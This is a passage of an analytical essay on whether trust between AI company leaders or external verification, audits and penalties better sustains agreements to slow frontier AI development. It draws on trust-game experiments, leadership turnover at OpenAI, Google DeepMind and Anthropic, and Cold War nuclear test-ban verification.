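Penalties also work well in general. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, which combined 187 measurements from social dilemmas, found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies with high trust, perhaps because people there expect others to help enforce the rules. This suggests that penalties don't work mostly by replacing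 trust, since we might then expect them to help least where people already trust each other.

Weak checks are the most worrying because they could be worse than none. Falk and Kosfeld found that the principal's payoff did not simply rise or fall as control became stricter. In the worked example, suppose a leader's shame at betraying a friend cuts his payoff from racing alone from 14 to 9, so he prefers the 10 he gets if both pace. The friend then insists on an audit with a 30% chance of catching him and a penalty of 10. If the audit offends him so much that he no longer feels any shame, he expects 14 − 3 = 11 from racing, and he races. With an 80% chance of detection, he would expect at most 6 from racing, so he would pace whether or not he was offended.

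The White House accord could have this weakness, since it provides for audits but no penalties. Its minimum standards might also come to seem sufficient. When experimenters required second players in a trust game to return at least 10%, 20% or 30% of the tripled money, voluntary returns above the minimum nearly disappeared.

### What contracts do between companies

Business researchers have argued for decades about whether contracts crowd out trust or support it, as Lumineau (2017) explains in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*. The best-known evidence that contracts support trust comes from *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002), which surveyed senior managers about their companies' purchases of information services. Managers who used more customised contracts also tended to work more closely with their suppliers,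 sharing more information and solving more problems jointly. Using both was associated with better results. The contract made expectations clear, and the relationship helped with whatever the contract had left out.

A survey can't show that contracts cause trust. Companies with good relationships may simply find it easier to write detailed contracts, or may spend more on both when a purchase is important. The managers were also buying a service they wanted, and a supplier of computer support doesn't usually gain a permanent lead over its customer by cheating.

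One experiment avoids part of this problem by varying trust and enforcement separately. More trust did not increase gains from trade when enforcement was poor, but increased them greatly when enforcement was good. Better enforcement also helped a great deal when trust was high. Similarly, raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 in the worked example made no difference until there was a penalty for racing alone.

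The content of a contract also seems to matter. Coordination clauses set out who does what and whom to call when something goes wrong, while control clauses set out what a party must not do and what happens if it does. In records of 102 business disputes, control clauses were associated with less faith in the other company's goodwill and less willingness to keep working together, while coordination clauses were associated with more confidence in its competence and more willingness to continue. A pacing agreement would need both kinds, but it might cause less resentment if the companies began with coordination clauses, such as a shared definition of a serious incident, before negotiating penalties.

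### When a check lets someone prove himself

These results fit together better if the effect of a check depends on what it reveals about the person who wants it and the person who accepts it. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum that binds only the agent, so the agent can reasonably take it as a sign of personal distrust. Later experiments found that the resulting loss of effort disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider's *Norms and Contracting* (2012) likewise found that a minimum both sides had agreed to often did not reduce effort. Amodei would therefore do better to propose evaluators for every frontier developer, including his own, than to demand them for OpenAI alone.

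A party can also volunteer for a check. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why this might build trust. He argues that because an untrustworthy state would make the same friendly speeches as a trustworthy one, a trustworthy state can convince others with a costly signal, an action that it is willing to take and an untrustworthy state isn't.

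An expensive signal doesn't necessarily show that its sender is honest. Suppose the developers will both race, for a payoff of 0, unless one convinces the other to pace. An honest developer would gain 10 from being believed. A cheat would gain 14, because it would race while its rival paced. If sending the signal meant burning 12 units of money, only the cheat would send it.

The signal has to hurt a cheat more than an honest developer. Suppose an honest developer loses only 3 by delaying its next model for a long time, since it meant to slow down anyway, but a cheat loses 15, since it was counting on being first. The honest developer delays because it still ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, while the cheat doesn't because it would end up with 14 − 15 = −1. Kydd's general result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual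 cooperation.

Kydd applied the idea to Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe persuaded Americans where speeches had not. This account of the end of the Cold War is less personal than Wheeler's, because the Americans could have learned the same thing from the withdrawals without meeting Gorbachev. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for it.

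By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks should have impressed rivals more than Amodei's essay did. But they would need to know that the delay really happened and that Anthropic wasn't just waiting for more chips. If they can't check, they have only Anthropic's word, so even signals that require a sacrifice need verification.

*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that American officials believed a signal when the Soviet leaders who sent it had put their own political positions at risk. A chief executive whose board might dismiss him for slowing down would be taking a similar risk. Amodei's position would be less at risk once Anthropic goes public, because the founders' control would protect him from angry shareholders, but he would still lose money if the company fell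 behind.

Making a check mandatory strengthens it as a control but weakens it as a signal of good faith. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, and rivals could reasonably take that as some evidence of good faith. If Congress required every company to admit evaluators, doing so would no longer distinguish an honest company from the others, but the law would restrain companies that would never have volunteered. That restraint probably matters more than the lost signal, since a single company racing can defeat the purpose of pacing. A company could still show good faith by going beyond what the law required.

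### From students to chief executives

Most of these participants risked a few dollars and could forget about the game afterwards. No laboratory can reproduce the stakes of competing to lead the AI industry, and even modest increases in stakes may change behaviour. Johnson and Mislin cite a study in rural Bangladesh in which trust fell as the amount of money rose.

*The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (Fehr and List, 2004) compared students with chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry in a trust experiment. The executives were considerably more trusting and more trustworthy. But both groups were least trustworthy when their partner threatened to fine them for returning too little money, and most trustworthy when the partner could have made the threat and chose not to. Most executives still made the threat, though a larger share of students did.

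This is the closest experimental evidence about AI leaders, and it suggests that their resentment of controls is worth taking seriously. But it doesn't show that they should leave out penalties, because a coffee executive who trusted the wrong partner lost only a little money and could see the partner's choice at the end of the game.

Behaviour outside the laboratory is mixed. *Honesty in the City* (Dufwenberg, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) found that taxi drivers in Mexico City, who would rarely expect to see a passenger again, were remarkably trustworthy even after haggling over the fare. *The Behavioralist Meets the Market* (List, 2006) found that sports memorabilia dealers rewarded generous buyers in the laboratory but behaved much more selfishly at their own stalls. Dealers who expected to see a buyer again supplied better quality only when an outside certifier could verify it.

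List's dealers resemble AI companies more than the taxi drivers do, because they were experienced competitors selling something whose quality customers couldn't easily judge. The prospect of future business kept the dealers honest only when somebody could check that quality.

The findings about how people react probably apply to AI executives better than the exact numbers do. Executives are likely to resent one-sided suspicion, as students do, and to learn something from choices that require a rival to give something up. The studies don't show that Hassabis can judge Altman's honesty with 54% accuracy, or that a face-to-face meeting would raise cooperation between their companies by 40 points.

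### Evidence that would settle the matter

Leaders' judgement would be easy to test directly. Each leader could privately write down how likely a rival was to keep a particular promise, such as waiting the full 14 days before using a new model for research. Forecasters who had never met the rival would make the same prediction from public information. Evaluators would later establish what happened, and someone could compare how accurate the predictions were. If Amodei predicted Google DeepMind's behaviour no better than the forecasters did, knowing Hassabis for 15 years would have done little to improve his predictions.

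The promises would have to be ones the companies were seriously tempted to break, because anyone can predict that a company will meet an easy deadline. If each promise had an even chance of being kept, it would take about 1,200 predictions to show reliably that a leader who was right 54% of the time was beating chance, but only about 20 for a leader who was right 80% of the time. The companies may never make 1,200 such promises, but an advantage that small would be useless to them anyway.

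Researchers could test whether checks damage goodwill by counting how often safety staff at different companies warn each other informally, before and after embedded evaluators arrive. Companies will probably admit evaluators at different times, which would help separate the evaluators' effect from industry-wide changes. If warnings fell after a company was forced to admit evaluators, but not after a company volunteered, that would support the idea that people resent being distrusted. Testing Malhotra and Murnighan's result would take longer, because it predicts that the damage will appear when an evaluator's contract ends and the companies have to decide whether they still believe each other.

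## What happens to an understanding when leaders fall out or leave

Suppose Amodei is right about Hassabis, and the two men agree that neither company will rush its next model. Their agreement could still fail, without bad faith on either side, if one of them leaves, loses power or changes his mind. This danger is called key-person risk.

A leader's departure is easy to see because companies announce it. A loss of internal power is harder to spot, since a leader may keep a senior title and still answer the phone while someone else decides when training starts. A leader may also change their mind without anyone knowing until they act on it.

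OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. Greg Brockman, the board's chair and the company's president, resigned that evening. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted for the dismissal, but by Monday he had signed a letter demanding that the board reverse it.

### How long four leaders last

Suppose each of four leaders has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all four are still there after three years is 0.9¹², or about 28%. For two leaders, it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

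These figures count only departures. If each leader also has a 5% yearly chance of losing internal power and a 5% yearly chance of changing their mind, the chance that all four avoid all three risks for three years falls to about 8%. But departures may not be independent. If the same events always drove out all four leaders together, the chance of keeping all four would be the same as for one leader, about 73%.

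A leader's departure ends an understanding only if the successor doesn't adopt it. The table shows the chance that an understanding survives three years with different kinds of successor, assuming that only departures can end it.

| How often successors keep the promise | Two leaders | Four leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53% | 28% |
| Half the time | 74% | 54% |
| Nine times in ten | 94% | 89% |

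Turnover also weakens the reason for keeping a promise. In the repeated version of the worked example, a leader kept his word only if he gave enough weight, *δ*, to the next quarter. If each of four leaders has a 90% chance of staying for a year, and their understanding ends as soon as one leaves, it has a 0.9⁴ (about 66%) chance of lasting the year, or 90% per quarter. A leader with no other reason for impatience would then have a *δ* of 0.9. That is far more than the 0.29 he needs in ordinary times, but it is exactly the minimum when racing at the right moment is worth 100, so any further impatience would lead him to race.

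The 10% rate is roughly consistent with OpenAI's history. Of its eleven founders in December 2015, three were still there nine years later, which implies that about 13% left each year. Anthropic has done much better, with all seven co-founders still sharing control after more than five years. At 10% a year, the chance of that would have been below 3%. Founders who own a large part of the same successful company have similar reasons to stay.

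### Musk and the other founders of OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit co-chaired by Musk and Altman. Its founders understood that it would develop AI for everyone's benefit and that Musk would pay for much of the work. Its certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain, but the founders never signed a contract with Musk defining what would count as abandoning the mission. When Musk first sued in 2024, he relied on a "Founding Agreement", and OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed.

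Emails made public through the dispute show that by the autumn of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, because the nonprofit couldn't raise enough money. They fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive, and Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared he would end up with absolute control. According to Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, Musk left in February 2018, citing a conflict with the AI work at his car company, Tesla. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the following year.

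The case reached trial in April 2026, with Musk asking for $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to a nonprofit structure. He had given OpenAI about $38 million. The evidence most awkward for OpenAI was in Brockman's private notes, where he wrote in late 2017 that telling Musk they were committed to the nonprofit would be a lie if they converted it a few months later. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context.

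After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The jurors also never reached OpenAI's accusation that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to create a rival (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

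The founders had agreed on a purpose but not on how to tell whether one of them had betrayed it. More than ten years after they started, three weeks in court did not settle the question. An undefined promise to "pace" could lead to the same kind of dispute much sooner.

The quarrel also spread to the companies. xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. A different judge dismissed that case in June, ruling that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026)).

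The nonprofit survived as a foundation that appoints the for-profit company's board, but Musk's funding and his friendship with Altman ended. Yet in September 2026, four months after the verdict, the two men endorsed Amodei's essay within 90 minutes of each other. Rivals can evidently support the same idea in public even after their relationship is ruined, although neither man gave anything up by doing so.

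### The founders of Anthropic

Amodei and the colleagues who founded Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020. OpenAI had published a charter of its principles in 2018, but that wasn't enough to keep the group there. Amodei complained that he couldn't trust the people who were supposed to apply the charter. It stayed in place after the group left.

The trust within the group that left OpenAI lasted and became the basis of a competitor, Anthropic. This was a mixed result for anyone hoping for restraint. Anthropic has adopted waiting periods that OpenAI hasn't matched, but any agreement now has to include one more frontier developer.

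### Five days in November 2023

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that nobody should trust one person with AI, and that it was important that the board could fire him. OpenAI had put that power in writing. Its nonprofit board controlled the business and owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors.

Five months later the board used that power, saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had money at stake as well as loyalty, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. OpenAI went through two interim chief executives before Altman returned, five days after his dismissal. Only one of the four directors who had voted him out stayed on the board.

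The directors had the legal power, but almost everyone they needed to run the company sided with the man they had dismissed. They also hadn't given the staff enough evidence to judge the decision for themselves. A written power isn't always sturdier than a relationship, though supporters of verification sometimes assume it is. A board that tried to enforce a pacing commitment against a popular chief executive could face the same revolt, particularly if pacing lowered the value of employees' shares.

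When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023, any promise a rival had relied on him to keep would have become worthless. After he was reinstated the following Wednesday, the same promise would have been worth more than before, because he had shown that his board could hardly remove him.

### DeepMind inside Google

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders understood that they would keep a good deal of independence. Hassabis said in 2015 that the terms of the sale ruled out military uses of DeepMind's technology. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two sides had also signed an agreement giving an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. Google has never published the agreement or named the members of the board.

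DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. In December 2019 Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had championed the purchase of DeepMind, handed the running of the parent company to Pichai. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that DeepMind's work would instead come under a review council "staffed mostly by senior Google executives" (quoted in The Verge). DeepMind replied that it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. Outsiders cannot tell whether Page would have agreed to more, but DeepMind had to finish the negotiations with someone else.

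The restriction on military work lasted longer, but it ended too. In its public AI principles of 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that language in February 2025, and Hassabis himself helped explain the change to the public. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, recounts that he sent Hassabis a proposal about the deal. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, where it sat until Google signed, even though senior managers had insisted that the company wouldn't.

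On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called it the biggest overhaul of AI executives since Altman's dismissal. According to the messages to staff in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini development and frontier research, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis, now chairman, advises them both but has handed over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities".

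In interviews for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers described this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. One said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

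Hassabis had been out of day-to-day management for five weeks when he endorsed Amodei's essay in September. The new role may make him a better diplomat, since Pichai said it would let him focus fully on shaping the future of general AI. But a rival who wanted to know whether Google would delay a model would have to ask Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

The same gap appeared at the White House signing at the end of September, where Brockman and Pichai signed in place of Altman and Hassabis. Altman still runs OpenAI, so Brockman may have signed only because of a scheduling conflict. At Google, Hassabis had given the endorsement but no longer ran the lab, while Pichai signed without having publicly joined the September exchange. Only Amodei and Musk both endorsed and signed.

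### Leaders who stay and change their minds

Anthropic is the clearest example of a change of mind, because its leadership hardly changed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a written set of conditions for developing more capable models, had committed it to hold back a model that it couldn't make safe. Early in 2026 it revised the policy and, as Goldman reports, would no longer hold back on its own simply because it didn't yet know how to make a model safe. But by November it was delaying its next model on its own.

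Both changes may have been sensible responses to events, and the second was a move towards caution. But a rival planning around Anthropic's position would have reached three different conclusions about the same chief executive in January, March and November. The policy was in writing throughout, which usefully made the changes visible but did not prevent the company from making them.

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Later that month, he signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training its most powerful systems for six months.

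### What researchers have found about turnover

Business researchers have studied what happens to ties between companies when the people who manage those ties leave. *Role of Individual Attachments in the Dissolution of Interorganizational Relationships* (Seabright, Levinthal and Fichman, 1992) compared companies that had switched auditors with companies that hadn't. Companies were more likely to switch if their needs had changed, and less likely if the individuals responsible on each side had become attached. Attachment also weakened the effect of changed needs.

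This supports relying on relationships, because it suggests that personal ties can hold an arrangement together when circumstances work against it. It also implies that the arrangement loses this protection when the individuals leave. The example should also worry anyone planning AI audits, since an auditor who has grown attached to a client is a poor check on it. Partly for this reason, American law requires the partner in charge of a public company's audit to step down after five years.

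Joseph Broschak's *Managers' Mobility and Market Interface* (2004) found that business ties between advertising agencies and their clients were more likely to end after managers left. This is less certain for top managers. Broschak and Davis-Blake noted in *Do ties break from the changing of the guard* that earlier research on advertising had failed to find the effect for them. In *With or Without You* (2014), Broschak and Block asked whether it matters how many managers leave, how senior they are, and whether they leave the agency or the client.

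Rogan (2014), in *Executive Departures Without Client Losses*, found that agencies that lost more executives also lost more clients, even when she counted only the most senior people, such as chief executives and founders. Having several links to the same client generally helped agencies keep that client. But the links reduced the effect of departures only when they ran through other agencies in the same group that didn't compete with one another. When departures were high, a one-standard-deviation increase in such links cut the probability of losing a client by 80%, but links through competing sister agencies made almost no difference.

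Advertising clients are customers rather than rivals, so the figure won't carry over, but the pattern is still useful. An understanding between Anthropic and Google would be safer if their security teams, safety researchers and lawyers each had their own working contacts, and if those departments wanted the same thing. These contacts would protect it less if Google's safety researchers valued the arrangement while its product teams were trying to get around it.

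Political scientists have asked a similar question about countries. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They counted only new leaders who drew their support from different groups in society than their predecessors had. In non-democracies, such changes were associated with breaking alliances early, but in democracies they had no effect. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, later extended the argument to foreign policy more widely.

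A company is more like a non-democracy than a democracy, because a handful of directors or shareholders choose its leader and staff have no vote. If the parallel holds, new backers endanger an understanding more than a new leader does. Kavukcuoglu has worked with Hassabis for 13 years and might well share his views on safety. A rival should watch whether he answers to people who care more about catching up. Google announced the change when its main new model was months late.

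### Can a leader bind his successor?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development could become a race without time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

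On paper, this clause goes further than the pacing proposals, under which a company would only slow down. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival's values were good enough and whether it was close enough. If somebody argued today that Anthropic meets every condition, OpenAI's leaders could answer that Anthropic isn't ahead or isn't aligned with their values, and no outsider could overrule them. Nor would the clause bind a future leader who disagreed with it.

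OpenAI's charter commitment to assist a safety-minded rival came closest to being useful during the weekend of Altman's dismissal. Reuters reported at the time that the board approached Amodei about becoming chief executive and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he declined. Sutskever later confirmed in testimony for Musk's lawsuit that the directors had discussed a merger. If it had gone through, OpenAI would have joined such a rival much as the charter described, but only because four directors wanted it that weekend.

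An agreement binds successors better when withdrawing from it takes time and is public. The missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 required six months' notice of withdrawal. It stayed in force for 31 years, long after both men had left office, until the United States withdrew in 2019 over a Russian missile that it said broke the treaty. Developers could similarly sign contracts with evaluators that neither side can end without six months' public notice. A new chief executive could still withdraw, but rival developers would know six months before the evaluators left.

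### Anthropic's founders and their trust

Anthropic has tried to bind its future leaders through its ownership structure. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes that structure as set out in Anthropic's filing to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. The seven co-founders own that share jointly through a holding company, so each can give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do, without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days.

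This greatly lowers the risk from departures. At the same illustrative 10% rate, a particular founder has a 73% chance of still being there after three years, but there is about a 98% chance that at least three of the seven will be. After ten years, the chance that at least three remain falls to about 46%. The structure also protects the founders from investors who might want to replace them for slowing down, the kind of change in backers that Leeds and colleagues would worry about.

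This structure offers much less protection if the founders change their minds. If ordinary shareholders held the votes, they could in principle push back against a founder who abandoned a safety commitment, but here they don't. The seven founders have worked together since OpenAI and may well change their minds together. The trust is meant to be the remedy, because the directors it elects could dismiss Amodei. But OpenAI's board had the same power in 2023, and its dismissal of Sam Altman lasted only days. The trustees can also leave or be persuaded, and although the trust's powers have no end date, the company can amend them.

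Founder control replaces several moderate risks with one large one, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the founders want. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so when he complained in July that his rivals' talk was full of doom, no shareholder could have forced him to pace AI development. At Alphabet, Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes, so even Pichai's promise depends on two men who did not sign the accord. Founder control makes a willing leader's promise more dependable, but it also makes an unwilling leader harder to influence, and a pacing agreement needs the companies of both.

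### Testing whether promises outlive the people who made them

The frontier developers change leaders too rarely to provide much evidence. At 10% a year, six of them would take about 17 years to produce ten departures. Researchers could get results sooner by studying earlier promises. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and sixteen signed a similar list in Seoul in May 2024. Researchers could check whether each company kept each commitment, then compare companies that had since changed leaders with companies that hadn't, and commitments that outsiders could check with those they couldn't. If checkable commitments survived a change of leader and the others didn't, that would strongly support verification. If both survived equally well, key-person risk would matter less than this arithmetic suggests.

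Inflection AI, one of those companies, shows why the coding would need care. It signed in 2023, and in March 2024 its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Even if Inflection kept every promise after that, it would hardly matter, because the people who might have built something dangerous had left.

Amodei and Hassabis could run a smaller test by checking whether their companies have exchanged as many safety ideas since 5 August as before. The companies could also hold a drill. Their chief executives and chief scientists would be unreachable for a week while an evaluator staged a mock escape by a model and timed how long the deputies took to warn the other companies. If the warnings came only after the leaders returned, the understanding would depend on those leaders, regardless of what the companies had written down.

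## What Cold War scientists' back-channels achieved and where they failed

An understanding between two chief executives can end when either of them leaves. Ties between their scientists might last longer, and some people hope such ties could help bring about a formal agreement, or even replace one. American and Soviet scientists tested that hope for more than thirty years through back-channels, meaning unofficial communication between individuals on opposing sides.

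The best-known back-channel began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Two years earlier, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to assess the danger of nuclear weapons together. The Pugwash Conferences were private and participants spoke only for themselves, so they could try out ideas without committing their governments to them. Many also advised their governments and could report what they had heard. The Soviet scientists were not fully independent, because their state decided who could travel.

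In *Arms Control Physics*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel describes how American scientists told Soviet scientists in 1964 that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary. Eight years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting those defences. The scientists may have contributed to the treaty, but other events in those eight years may have too.

### Three inspections or eight

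The talks on banning nuclear tests left a clearer record. By the late 1950s, people around the world feared fallout, and a ban would also have made new weapons harder to develop. The difficulty was verifying a ban on underground tests, because the tremor from a small explosion can look like an earthquake.

In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side, met in Geneva to work out whether a nuclear test ban could be policed. Their governments had sent them, so this was not a back-channel, but both sides hoped that scientists could settle a question diplomats hadn't. The Conference of Experts agreed that a worldwide network of about 170 staffed posts, with some ships, could detect explosions down to five kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of tremors that the instruments couldn't identify.

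This consensus broke down within months. American underground tests that autumn suggested that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Opponents of a ban then argued that the Soviet Union could muffle a test 300-fold by setting it off in a huge cavern. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls that claim exaggerated. Any agreement that depends on what today's AI evaluations can detect will face the same doubts about detection and evasion, probably sooner.

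Meanwhile, both sides stopped testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union offered on 31 March 1958 to halt its tests if the United States and Britain did the same, and the moratorium began seven months and "many hurried tests" later, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). AI companies that agreed to slow down from a fixed date might similarly rush through as many training runs as they could before it. The testing moratorium lasted nearly three years, under two American presidents, with no inspectors. The Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. CNA attributes its end partly to doubts about verification and partly to domestic pressure to resume testing.

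Pugwash made its most concrete contribution a year later, at a private conference in London in September 1962. American and Soviet scientists there proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would not need foreign staff. The host country would hand over the sealed recordings at intervals, and the other side would check the seals and read them. The scientists hoped that enough boxes would reduce the need for inspectors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the idea part of his negotiating position by offering to accept three boxes on Soviet soil.

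Khrushchev also offered two or three inspections a year, believing this was what Washington wanted. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, and Khrushchev understood Dean to have said two to four would be enough. Kennedy wrote back that there seemed to have been "some misunderstanding". Dean said he had mentioned only one figure, eight to ten, which was already a large reduction.

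| | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year the USSR would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | None, for a limited ban | None |

Soviet officials maintained that each country's own instruments were good enough and that inspections were unnecessary. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US arms control agency, therefore describes Khrushchev's offer to allow inspections as a "political concession". In April 1963 he complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor carrying messages between him and Kennedy, that he had talked his ministers into three inspections and then looked foolish at home when the Americans asked for eight.

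The difference between three and seven inspections mattered little in practice. If the instruments recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 6% chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and 14% with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but with either number a cheat would still have a good chance of escaping inspection. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, attribute the numbers to politics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed Kennedy not to go below five or six, and hard-liners held Khrushchev to three. A clearer conversation would have spared Khrushchev the embarrassment, but it might not have closed the gap, especially as Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate.

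When negotiators arrived in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would permit no inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The talks turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from a distance. ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, notes that the three governments signed the treaty 21 days after the talks began. The treaty greatly reduced fallout. But the National Security Archive points out that it also made underground testing routine, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

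Informal discussion worked much better for the black boxes than for the inspection numbers, because misremembering an offer does serious harm, while it hardly matters who first suggested a sealed seismometer. If a rival says it will wait "a few weeks" before training its next model, a chief executive should get the exact number in writing before telling the board.

### "Let's invite them to Moscow"

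Twenty-two years later, Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to stop testing, and this time the Soviet leader had a physicist advising him. Yevgeny Velikhov, a fusion researcher and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, already knew several American physicists, including Frank von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a small arms-control group. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel recalls that Velikhov was wearing a Princeton tie when they first met, at a Moscow airport in 1983.

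Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a credible third party might come and check.

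Von Hippel found three candidates. When he met Velikhov in his Moscow office in April 1986, Velikhov asked, "Got any ideas?" and, on hearing about the candidates, said, "Let's invite them to Moscow!" Two soon dropped out. An association of legislators couldn't take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration wouldn't let the US Geological Survey participate. That left Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. He had brought NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, who could sign for the organisation.

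The two sides made their agreement on 28 May, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The agreement provided for three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July, six weeks later.

Personal trust got the Americans and their instruments into a secret Soviet military region. Gorbachev trusted Velikhov, Velikhov trusted von Hippel to find suitable people, and Cochran trusted Velikhov to arrange access. But a sceptic in Washington didn't have to trust any of these men about whether the Soviet Union was testing, because he could look at recordings from instruments that the Americans had chosen, brought and helped to run.

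The seismologists began with instruments on the surface and planned permanent ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. NRDC expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions on the test site as small as a few tons. The instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, which helped to answer one objection to a ban, that a country could cheat by waiting for an earthquake and using it to mask a test.

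Von Hippel showed Gorbachev why hiding a nuclear test behind an earthquake might fail. A seismic array in Norway had once recorded an Aleutian earthquake and a small Soviet test at nearly the same time. The earthquake masked the explosion at frequencies between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, but its signal was weaker between 3.2 and 5.2, and there the explosion stood out clearly, although it was only half a kiloton, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

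The first recordings from Kazakhstan showed earthquakes but no tests. The seismologists gave copies to congressional supporters of a test ban, and on 8 August the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests for a year. Negotiators for the House and Senate dropped the measure two months later. Gorbachev let Soviet testing resume in February 1987. Congress did not force a halt to American testing until October 1992, and the worldwide treaty that followed in 1996 has not entered into force.

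Even the monitoring was one-sided for two years, because the Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device the administration preferred. The Soviet seismologists reached Nevada in 1988.

It isn't clear who approved the project on the Soviet side. Velikhov told von Hippel that hard-liners in the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, objected strongly. When Gorbachev then suggested not going ahead, Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997* (1997), Velikhov says he had prior permission from Gorbachev and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who headed the general staff. Both stories could be true if Gorbachev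 agreed privately before consulting his colleagues.

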